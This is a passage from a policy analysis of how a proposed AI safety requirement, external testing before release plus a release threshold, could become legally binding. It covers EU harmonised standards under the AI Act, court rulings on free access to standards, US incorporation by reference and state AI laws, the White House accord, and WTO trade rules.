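An EU government or the European Parliament can object after the fifth step if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A standard containing part (a) of the example requirement could lose its legal effect this way after years of use, though CEN and CENELEC could continue to sell it.

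The European Commission also pays for some of the drafting. It has given CEN-CENELEC several grants for AI standards, and it says such grants can cover secretariat work or outside experts who fill gaps in a committee's knowledge. Paying for outside experts could matter for dangerous-capability testing, because few people who know the subject have employers willing to send them to standards meetings.

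### Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act

Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption of conformity to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under the article, the Commission must request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The Commission could therefore request a standard on dangerous-capability testing without a change in the law.

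Article 41 deals with failure. It lets the Commission write **common specifications**, which are technical requirements that it adopts itself and that carry the same presumption. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- none of the European standards bodies accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
- the standard does too little to protect fundamental rights;
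- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Commission also can't adopt common specifications if it has already cited a suitable standard in the Official Journal or expects to cite one within a reasonable time. If it later cites a standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the common specifications. Until then, a company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

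The power to write its own specifications gives the Commission some leverage over a slow committee, but it would need the staff and expertise to write them. When the AI standards ran late, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems instead of using this power.

Common specifications are contentious even as a fallback. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organization that promotes open technologies, reports critics' concern that they could become a parallel route within the standards system. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants the Commission to use them only as a last resort. It also notes that a separate legislative package, Omnibus IV, proposes a different procedure for adopting them.

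### What a company must do if it ignores the standard

A provider of a high-risk system must keep a technical file that lists any harmonised standards the provider has applied. If there are none, the file must describe in detail how the system meets each requirement, and an authority that inspects the file can disagree. According to johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*, manufacturers that don't comply with a standard must withdraw the product or prove compliance by other means, which are often costly.

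Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces at a distance, can assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they must pay a notified body to do the assessment. Providers of hiring software and most other listed high-risk systems can assess their own products whether or not they apply a standard, so ignoring one mainly exposes them to more paperwork and legal risk.

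Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act. A company that meets the Act's requirements by an unusual method has not breached it, so it owes no fine.

### The AI request and its missed deadlines

The Commission made its first AI request, M/593, in May 2023. The AI Act was still a draft then and was not published in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the experts started work on standards for a law whose wording could change. In mid-2025 the Commission issued a second decision, C(2025) 3871, to align the request with the final Act. CEN-CENELEC call this decision M/613 and treat it as an amendment.

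The ten areas in the request don't correspond one-to-one to standards. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the JTC 21 secretariat, lists five main documents: a framework for trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Others deal with datasets, bias and computer vision. Smith complains in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that some sources put the total as high as 40.

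| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| **May 2023** | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| **April 2025** | The deadline passes without a finished standard |
| **Mid-2025** | The Commission issues the second decision |
| **October 2025** | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| **July 2026** | The EU postpones the high-risk rules; CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, on quality management |
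| **14 October 2026** | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
| **December 2027** | The rules start to apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| **August 2028** | The rules start to apply to AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as lifts |

Official accounts differ on the second deadline. The European Parliament's briefing gives August 2025, while the slides give August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The difference hardly matters because only EN 18286 was ready by the later date.

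EN 18286 appears to be the only AI standard to have completed the route by early December 2026. Public comment on the risk management draft closed in Germany on 11 November, so publication before the end of the year is unlikely. The presumption of conformity that EN 18286 now provides will have little practical use until December 2027, because the duty it covers, in Article 17 of the Act, doesn't apply before then.

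The postponement could have given CEN and CENELEC more control over when the high-risk rules took effect than they wanted. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date as a backstop. A disagreement in a drafting group could then have delayed the rules, up to that final date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply whether or not the remaining standards are finished.

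### How a private text became part of EU law

In the leading case, James Elliott Construction sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock made it swell, which cracked the floors and walls, and Elliott spent about €1.5 million on repairs before suing. The dispute depended partly on whether the rock met a European standard for such materials, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a standard written by a private association.

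In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. CEN had drafted it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference, and EU law gave it legal effects. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and it left the Irish courts to decide under Irish contract law whether the rock was good enough to sell.

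The ruling would affect part (a) if a cited standard ever contained it. Suppose a developer owned shares in the evaluator it hired, and a competitor argued that the evaluator wasn't independent. A national court could ask the Court of Justice what "independent" means in the standard, and the answer would apply throughout the EU. The Court of Justice could not give such a ruling on an identical clause in an uncited ISO standard.

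### Free access to the text

If standards are part of EU law, people have a strong claim to read them without paying. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four CEN standards that EU rules on toys and chemicals relied on. According to *Is It Really All about the Money*, a journal article on the case, the Commission refused because disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, specifically its copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

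The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects", according to its press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024).

The applicants' lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", Euronews (2024) reported. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), CEN-CENELEC instead welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed denying harmonised standards copyright altogether. CEN-CENELEC's reading has proved more accurate so far, since national standards bodies set up platforms where people can consult the standards and the associations kept their copyright.

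A second ruling, on 21 April 2026, extended the principle to ISO standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted regulators to enforce the EU's limits on cigarette emissions, which the Tobacco Products Directive requires laboratories to measure by ISO methods. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* explains that people must have free access to these standards to check whether companies obey the law. The methods apply although the Official Journal has not published them, and the EU must pay for the access. Clarke-Williams (2026) wrote in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO might have to open many of its standards to the public.

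These rulings make it easier for a journalist or a small evaluator to check whether a developer has followed a cited version of part (a). They also make a secret annex harder to defend. The Commission could perhaps withhold hazardous test questions under the public security exception in EU rules on access to documents. But a developer would then have to comply with EU law that its critics, and possibly its competitors, could not read. This is another reason to keep the questions out of the standard.

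### The case that ISO and IEC brought

On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to give people who had asked for them access to standards belonging to ISO and IEC. The two associations sued to annul the decision. The General Court's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), the official notice of case T-631/24, sets out their main arguments:

- The 2024 judgment concerned European harmonised standards, and the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also required disclosure of international ones.
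- Disclosure harms international relations, because WTO agreements rely on ISO and IEC standards and protect intellectual property.
- The Commission took their property without fair compensation.
- It would give the standards to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law doesn't apply.
- It failed to consult them first.

The case still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. The cigarette ruling weakens the first argument, at least for ISO standards that an EU law requires people to use. But it helps ISO and IEC financially, since the Court said the EU must pay for access.

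ISO and IEC went to the EU's court to protect their texts, and they have no treaty immunity that would let them ignore the outcome. The dispute arose because the Commission holds and uses those texts, not because of Swiss law.

Even a partial defeat could make ISO and IEC reluctant to let CEN and CENELEC adopt their standards for citation, because customers elsewhere may stop paying for the original if Europeans can read the adopted version for free. In an earlier article, IBF Solutions warned for this reason of a "decoupling" of European and international standardisation, and of a loss of income for the national organizations that support technical committees.

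The joint AI logging standard could be an early test of whether ISO and IEC will withhold their standards from the EU. If they withheld this one, or if the Commission preferred to avoid a dispute with them, JTC 21 would have to write a separate European standard, and developers selling inside and outside the EU would need to meet two logging standards. A payment from the EU would probably prevent this, because ISO and IEC have more to gain from European use of their standards than from withholding them.

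### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. Adach (2026) writes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a paper for the lobby group OpenForum Europe, that the proposal would repeal the current regulation, which has struggled with uncertainty over the legal status of harmonised standards and with fast-changing fields such as software.

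The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Several of its provisions would affect the example requirement:

- **Other standards bodies.** EUbusiness reports that they could contribute to technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialized. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ understands the proposal to let the Commission address requests to them directly.
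- **Interim documents.** A company could use an unfinished set of standards to support its claim to comply. A test procedure might then gain some legal value before a committee had agreed on everything around it.
- **Published participants.** Standards bodies would have to list the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. That would go some way to answering the complaint about undisclosed affiliations in JTC 21.
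- **Free access.** Dedicated repositories would hold the standards that support EU law.

Dangerous-capability testing is highly specialized, so the first provision could help part (a) a lot. The provision would also weaken the position of CEN and CENELEC, which, along with ETSI, are the only bodies that write harmonised standards.

Groups that represent smaller companies and consumers are more cautious. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations, welcomes the aims of the reform but calls for stronger representation of small firms. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer group ANEC supports focused amendments rather than an overhaul and says faster procedures must not make the work less inclusive or transparent. The European Parliament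 and EU governments still have to agree on a text, so Regulation 1025/2012 applies for now.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI request covers only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, in force since August 2025, which are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but the Commission has not asked anyone to write the standards.

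A **code of practice** fills the gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter comes closer to the example requirement than any AI standard so far. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to have a model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. They also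 promise to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to release a model only if it meets them.

That gives the EU most of part (a) and a weak form of part (b), in which each company chooses its own threshold. The code took about ten months to write. After the first request, JTC 21 needed more than three years to publish one standard on a more familiar subject. The main reason for the difference is probably that the experts who wrote the code didn't need consensus among companies or a vote by national bodies.

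The code of practice has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets its duties, but it doesn't get the presumption of conformity. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it then has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, so refusing to sign carries more risk than it did at first.

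Article 41 requires the Commission to ask for a standard before it can turn the code into common specifications. As adopted in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules for these duties if it found the code inadequate.

### Should private committees decide what risk is acceptable?

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and standards writers have to turn all three into requirements that an auditor can check. Engineers can express the safety of a lift as a breaking load, but for hiring software someone has to decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, or how much human checking is enough. Critics think elected or publicly accountable people should make such decisions.

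ANEC takes this view but does not want to abandon standards. In its statement on the reform, which CEN-CENELEC published, it describes standardisation as a technical tool that must follow political decisions. It wants clearer requests, and wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also proposes a permanent group of specialists inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess drafts. Yeung and Shaw go further and propose that the Commission itself issue some specifications.

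The objection also has a constitutional version. Since 1958, the *Meroni* judgment has barred EU institutions from delegating wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. If a committee in Brussels decides in practice how much discrimination or danger the law tolerates, the Commission may have delegated too much.

Defenders answer that the Commission has kept control. It writes the request, sends observers to the meetings and can refuse to cite the finished standard. Governments and the Parliament can object, courts can interpret the text, and no company has to follow it. CEN-CENELEC also describe JTC 21 as the broadest group of stakeholders ever to work on European AI standards, including trade unions, consumer groups, academics and industry. Few officials have the expertise to write specifications for accuracy or cybersecurity, and an agency that hired the same industry experts as consultants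 would not necessarily be more independent.

The reply is convincing on formal powers but less convincing in practice. Refusing to cite a standard that is already late creates a problem for the Commission too, and a formal objection from the Parliament comes after thousands of hours of drafting, so officials will be tempted to accept a mediocre text. ANEC's proposal for permanent assessors would help more than another round of consultation.

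The risk management draft suggests a different worry. Legislators left standards bodies to judge what risk is acceptable, and the committee passed that judgment on to the companies whose products create the risk. It let each provider set the criteria rather than imposing its own view on the public. For a contested requirement such as part (b), any process that depends on consensus will most likely produce this result. Moving the drafting to the Commission would change it only if officials were willing to choose a number.

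### The example requirement on the European route

| Step | Part (a): outside testing before release | Part (b): no release above a common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Stops here at present; Article 40 allows a request, but the Commission hasn't made one | Stops here; the AI Act contains no common threshold for a standard to support |
| **Acceptance** | Likely, because refusal would invite common specifications | Doubtful, since the associations could say that the choice belongs to legislators |
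| **Drafting** | Feasible, with pressure to allow internal testing too | National bodies would probably replace the threshold with criteria that each provider sets |
| **Assessment** | The testing could pass; the demand for an outsider goes beyond the Act | The threshold would correspond to no duty in the Act |
| **Citation** | Possible, at least for the clauses on testing | Possible only for a weaker text, or after a change in the law |
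| **Presumption** | A developer that followed the standard would benefit, but others could use a different method | None for the threshold itself |

Part (a) depends more on a decision by the Commission than on votes in JTC 21. A proposer would do best to approach the AI Office, which could base the request on the code of practice and ask for a method of external evaluation. Even then, a developer could test its model internally and argue that it had complied with Article 55. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make an outside evaluator compulsory.

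A request could also lead to weaker safety rules. The Act lets providers use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Companies that dislike the code's commitment to hire outside evaluators would have good reason to join the drafting and push for a milder standard, because the standard would have more legal effect than the code. The Commission should therefore make the code's terms the minimum in its request and be prepared to refuse citation if the draft falls below them.

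Part (b) depends on legislation. Parliament and the governments could set a threshold in the Act, or authorize the Commission to set one and revise it as tests improve. They could then request a standard for the measurement. Companies would have to obey the threshold whether or not they used the standard. Without such a law, the Commission can still restrict a particular model it considers too dangerous. But each time, it would have to do its own evaluation and then make the case against a developer that may have met every available standard.

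## Making a standard binding in the United States and through trade rules

American law has no general counterpart to the EU's presumption of conformity. Federal agencies, purchasing offices, courts and state legislatures can each give a private standard some legal weight, but they act separately and for different purposes. None of them needs the standard to come from an American body.

### What federal agencies do with private standards

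The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where they can, rather than write their own. An agency may refuse if using such a standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but it must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus standards body by its procedures, which must include open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. An agency can therefore use a standard from ISO in Geneva as readily as one from IEEE in New York. NIST's own documents don't qualify as voluntary consensus standards because NIST, a government agency, decides their content, but other agencies may still use them.

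The Act guides an agency's choice of standard once the agency has a task, but gives the agency no new power to regulate. No federal agency has a general power to require tests of AI models before release. If SC 42 published part (a) of the example requirement, most agencies could not impose it on developers.

A US agency with the power to regulate can make a private standard compulsory by citing it in a regulation, a method called **incorporation by reference**. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the people affected must be able to obtain the standard. The regulation covers only the edition it cites, so the agency must issue a new rule to adopt a later edition. That would be awkward for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, which may go out of date in months.

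Congress avoided this problem for toys in 2008 by making a safety standard from ASTM, a standards body in Pennsylvania, compulsory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejects it. A similar statute for part (a) would allow the test to be updated as models change, but it would also give a private committee much of the future rule-making. The agency's power to reject revisions would be the main answer to a constitutional objection to this delegation, which is similar to the objection that critics of the EU system base on the *Meroni* judgment.

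Readers in the United States also have some right to free copies of standards. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed Public.Resource.Org, one of the non-profits in the EU toy case, to post standards online for free once regulations had incorporated them. A test with secret questions would be hard to reconcile with this system, as it is with the European one.

### Government purchasing

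A purchasing office can put a standard into a contract without waiting for Congress. The Defense Department already requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet NIST's SP 800-171, a set of cybersecurity requirements that is voluntary for everyone else. A contractor that falsely claims to meet them can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity terms in 15 Defense Department and NASA contracts and subcontracts.

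The government could require part (a) in the same way for any model it buys. A developer could refuse and lose the sale, but the largest developers want government business and would probably not keep a separate, untested model for everyone else. The next administration could drop this requirement just as easily.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A standard can carry weight in American courts even if no official has endorsed it. In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side may point to a published standard or to what the rest of the industry does.

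Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the model's developer, which never had it tested. The hospital could show the jury an SC 42 standard containing part (a) and evidence that rival developers follow it. It would still have to prove that a test would have prevented the attack, which could be difficult. If a regulation had incorporated the standard, courts in many states would treat the developer's failure to follow it as negligence in itself.

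Injured people can also sue a standards body over a weak standard. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held the association partly liable to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, because it had not recommended an indirect test that might have screened out the blood. A California appeals court rejected a similar claim in 1999. If a body publishes a weakened version of part (a), the state where an injured person sues may therefore matter more than where the body is based.

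### How state AI laws use standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and doesn't require developers to adopt one, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it relies on its own methods.

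However, the developer must also "comply with" its framework. If the framework commits the company to an SC 42 standard, that voluntary standard becomes legally binding on the company, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer therefore takes on less legal risk by promising little than by committing to a demanding standard.

SB 53 covers both subjects of the example requirement in the same way. A developer's framework must describe its capability thresholds and its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When a large developer releases a model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, and it may report that they were not involved at all.

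The law can also give federal guidance some legal effect. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal document on incident reporting instead of the state's own rule, if the document is at least as strict. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 include notifying the government, so the office could consider them as a substitute.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to the example requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes that version as requiring companies to "avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks", which resembled part (b) but had no measurable threshold. The Act had also contained an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry,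 according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The version of the bill before final passage repeats California's wording on standards (Illinois General Assembly, *SB 315*). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million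 for each later violation.

In accounting, that phrase refers to standards from bodies such as the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), but its meaning for an AI safety audit is unsettled. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, SC 42's 2025 standard for firms that certify AI management systems. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the Act and whether its controls work, but does not have to test a model. A developer with a lax framework could pass, so the audit is no substitute for part (a).

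**Texas and Colorado** wrote laws that let companies use compliance with named standards as a defence. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its risk framework. The company can also rely on another nationally or internationally recognized framework, which should cover ISO/IEC 42001.

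Colorado's 2024 Act on discrimination by AI offered a similar defence to companies that corrected a violation and followed the "latest version" of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or a recognized equivalent. It also required companies using high-risk systems to consider those documents when designing their risk programmes. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 while they reconsidered it, so a company should check the current text before relying on it.

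When a state law bases a defence on the latest version of NIST's framework, NIST can change the conditions for that defence by revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the framework. Such a revision could make a defence under a state discrimination law easier to obtain, even though state legislators had not voted on the change.

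### Federal efforts to override the states

The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois went ahead with its law despite the order.

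Some developers accept the state laws. OpenAI has endorsed their common template as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A federal statute could copy that template, or remove the state duties and put little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that lets agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards. This would give agencies the regulatory power that the 1995 Act assumes they already have.

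### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
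2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

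The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum standards. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to agree on shared standards and best practices. The published terms give no role to ISO, IEEE, NIST or any other standards body.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the government to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust the companies to define safety by themselves. He would add business users, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members. Without them, the organization would fail OMB's tests of openness and balance, so federal agencies would have no duty to prefer its standards. It would also be unlikely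 to qualify for the limit on antitrust damages that protects open standards bodies.

Standards bodies may still become involved through the auditors, who need criteria to audit against. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. She is right that it leaves these points undefined, though her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications. AICPA has already joined the company AIUC in offering a combined audit and certification for AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Accountants could therefore settle how AI audits work before SC 42 does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organization to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either test their own models or choose who does.

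The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026). For now, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks bad publicity and White House displeasure.

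Lying about compliance is riskier than openly failing to comply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have been audited could therefore face a penalty in California, while one that openly missed the deadline probably would not.

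The accord lacks both parts of the example requirement. Its auditor checks a company's controls but doesn't have to test each model before release, and the accord sets no threshold. The administration has handled testing before release separately. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order signed around the start of June 2026 provides for a review that the government describes as a voluntary collaboration. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

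*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the US government was keeping its framework for the most advanced models private, which annoyed smaller developers. A private framework can guide the companies that have seen it, but outside auditors can't check models against it, and agencies can't incorporate it by reference.

### When world trade law favours an international standard

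The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies when a government makes product requirements compulsory. Under Article 2.4, the government must use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished "as a basis" for its rules. It may depart from them if they would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate aim, such as safety. Article 5.4 contains a similar rule for testing and certification procedures.

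Governments also have an incentive to follow international standards. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a legitimate aim and matches an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. An ISO standard can therefore influence regulation in a country that never sent anyone to SC 42.

The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

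The United States holds that any body following these principles can produce international standards, wherever it is based and whether its members are countries, companies or individuals. That would include IEEE. The EU's Regulation 1025/2012 recognizes only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standards bodies. Each position suits the side that holds it, because many standards bodies with worldwide sales are American, while European countries have many votes in ISO and IEC.

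Two disputes give some guidance. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU should have used the standard, and that a standard can count even if the international body did not adopt it by consensus. SC 42 might therefore give part (a) some weight in trade law by publishing it as a technical specification after it failed as a full standard.

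In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body decided that the parties to a dolphin-protection agreement were not an international standards body, because new countries could join only by invitation. NIST's consortium, which screens its members, would almost certainly fail this test, as would a club of six AI companies. IEEE has a much better case for passing, though an opponent could cite the effect of American sanctions on its members in Cuba, which belongs to the WTO.

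### A country that wants to require either part

Suppose Kenya wants to require part (a), and SC 42 has published a standard on outside testing. Kenya could base its law on the standard and rely on the presumption in Article 2.5. If no standard existed, Kenya could write its own rule, but if the rule was likely to affect trade significantly, it would have to notify other WTO members of the draft and consider their comments. In either case, Kenya could not treat American models worse than similar Chinese or Kenyan ones.

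Part (b) is harder, because SC 42 would probably let each developer choose its own threshold. If Kenya then set a common threshold, the United States could argue that Kenya should have used the international standard. Kenya could answer that letting developers choose their own thresholds is an ineffective way to prevent attacks. That is a good answer, and the United States, as the complaining country, would have to prove that the standard would have achieved Kenya's aim. Still, opponents of a strict national law can cite a weak international standard, which they couldn't do if SC 42 had published nothing.

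Whether the agreement covers AI models is also uncertain. It applies to goods, and a model used over the internet may be a service, which comes under a different WTO agreement with weaker rules on standards. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO committee in 2021, so it evidently thought the agreement might apply to at least some AI products.

Enforcement is weak too. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the Appellate Body has had no members since 2020, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing it. Direct American pressure would be a greater risk for Kenya, since NIST's AI centre has been instructed to guard against foreign rules it considers burdensome.

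### One text in three places

The comparison below assumes that ISO and IEC have published the SC 42 version of the example requirement as an International Standard. That version lets each developer set its own threshold.

| | United States | European Union | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On publication** | Voluntary, but usable as evidence in a negligence case | Voluntary, with no presumption of conformity | Voluntary |
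| **If a developer publicly adopts it** | Binding on a large developer in California that commits to it in its framework | Helps to show compliance with the duty to evaluate models, but the Commission may disagree | Depends on contracts and consumer law |
| **How a government could add legal force** | Purchase terms, a state law, or a federal rule if Congress grants the power | A Commission request, adoption by CEN and CENELEC, and citation in the Official Journal | A national law or regulation, with some protection under WTO rules |
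| **Strongest likely effect** | A legal duty with penalties | A presumption of conformity, while other methods remain lawful | A legal duty for models sold in Kenya |
| **Common threshold for release** | None, unless legislators add one | None, unless legislators add one | None, unless legislators add one |

The EU has the clearest procedure for giving the standard legal effect, but it would probably take years. California could be much quicker because no committee or legislature would have to vote.

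## Moving the work to another body or another country

NIST's leadership can leave a requirement out of its guidance, and US law can keep an engineer out of a closed discussion at IEEE. Supporters of the example requirement could then take the text to another standards body, move a body's legal seat, or turn to a treaty-based organization. A new forum may well help if one government has rejected the text, but it helps much less if an American engineer lacks an export licence, because she needs the same licence wherever the group meets.

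### Carrying a text between Geneva and Brussels

The Vienna Agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with IEC. Both agreements favour developing standards internationally. According to the slides in CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement* (2026), the two organizations aim for identical standards and prefer ISO to lead joint projects, though CEN may do so.

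The text of the Frankfurt Agreement, which CENELEC (2016) published, sets out the steps. Before CENELEC starts a standard of its own, it normally offers the project to IEC. When IEC puts a draft to the vote, CENELEC opens a vote on the same draft for the same period, and European national bodies vote in both organizations. The two results can differ:

- If both organizations approve the draft, each publishes the same text.
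- If only IEC approves, IEC publishes its standard, and CENELEC can drop the text or amend it for Europe.
- If only CENELEC approves, it can publish the draft as a European standard without IEC.

CENELEC calls its amendments "common modifications" and offers them to IEC for the next revision. Europe may need these amendments to satisfy EU law, according to *European amendments to IEC standards* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety. CENELEC labels an unaltered IEC standard "EN IEC" and an amended one just "EN". CEN-CENELEC says about 80% of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC's or based on them.

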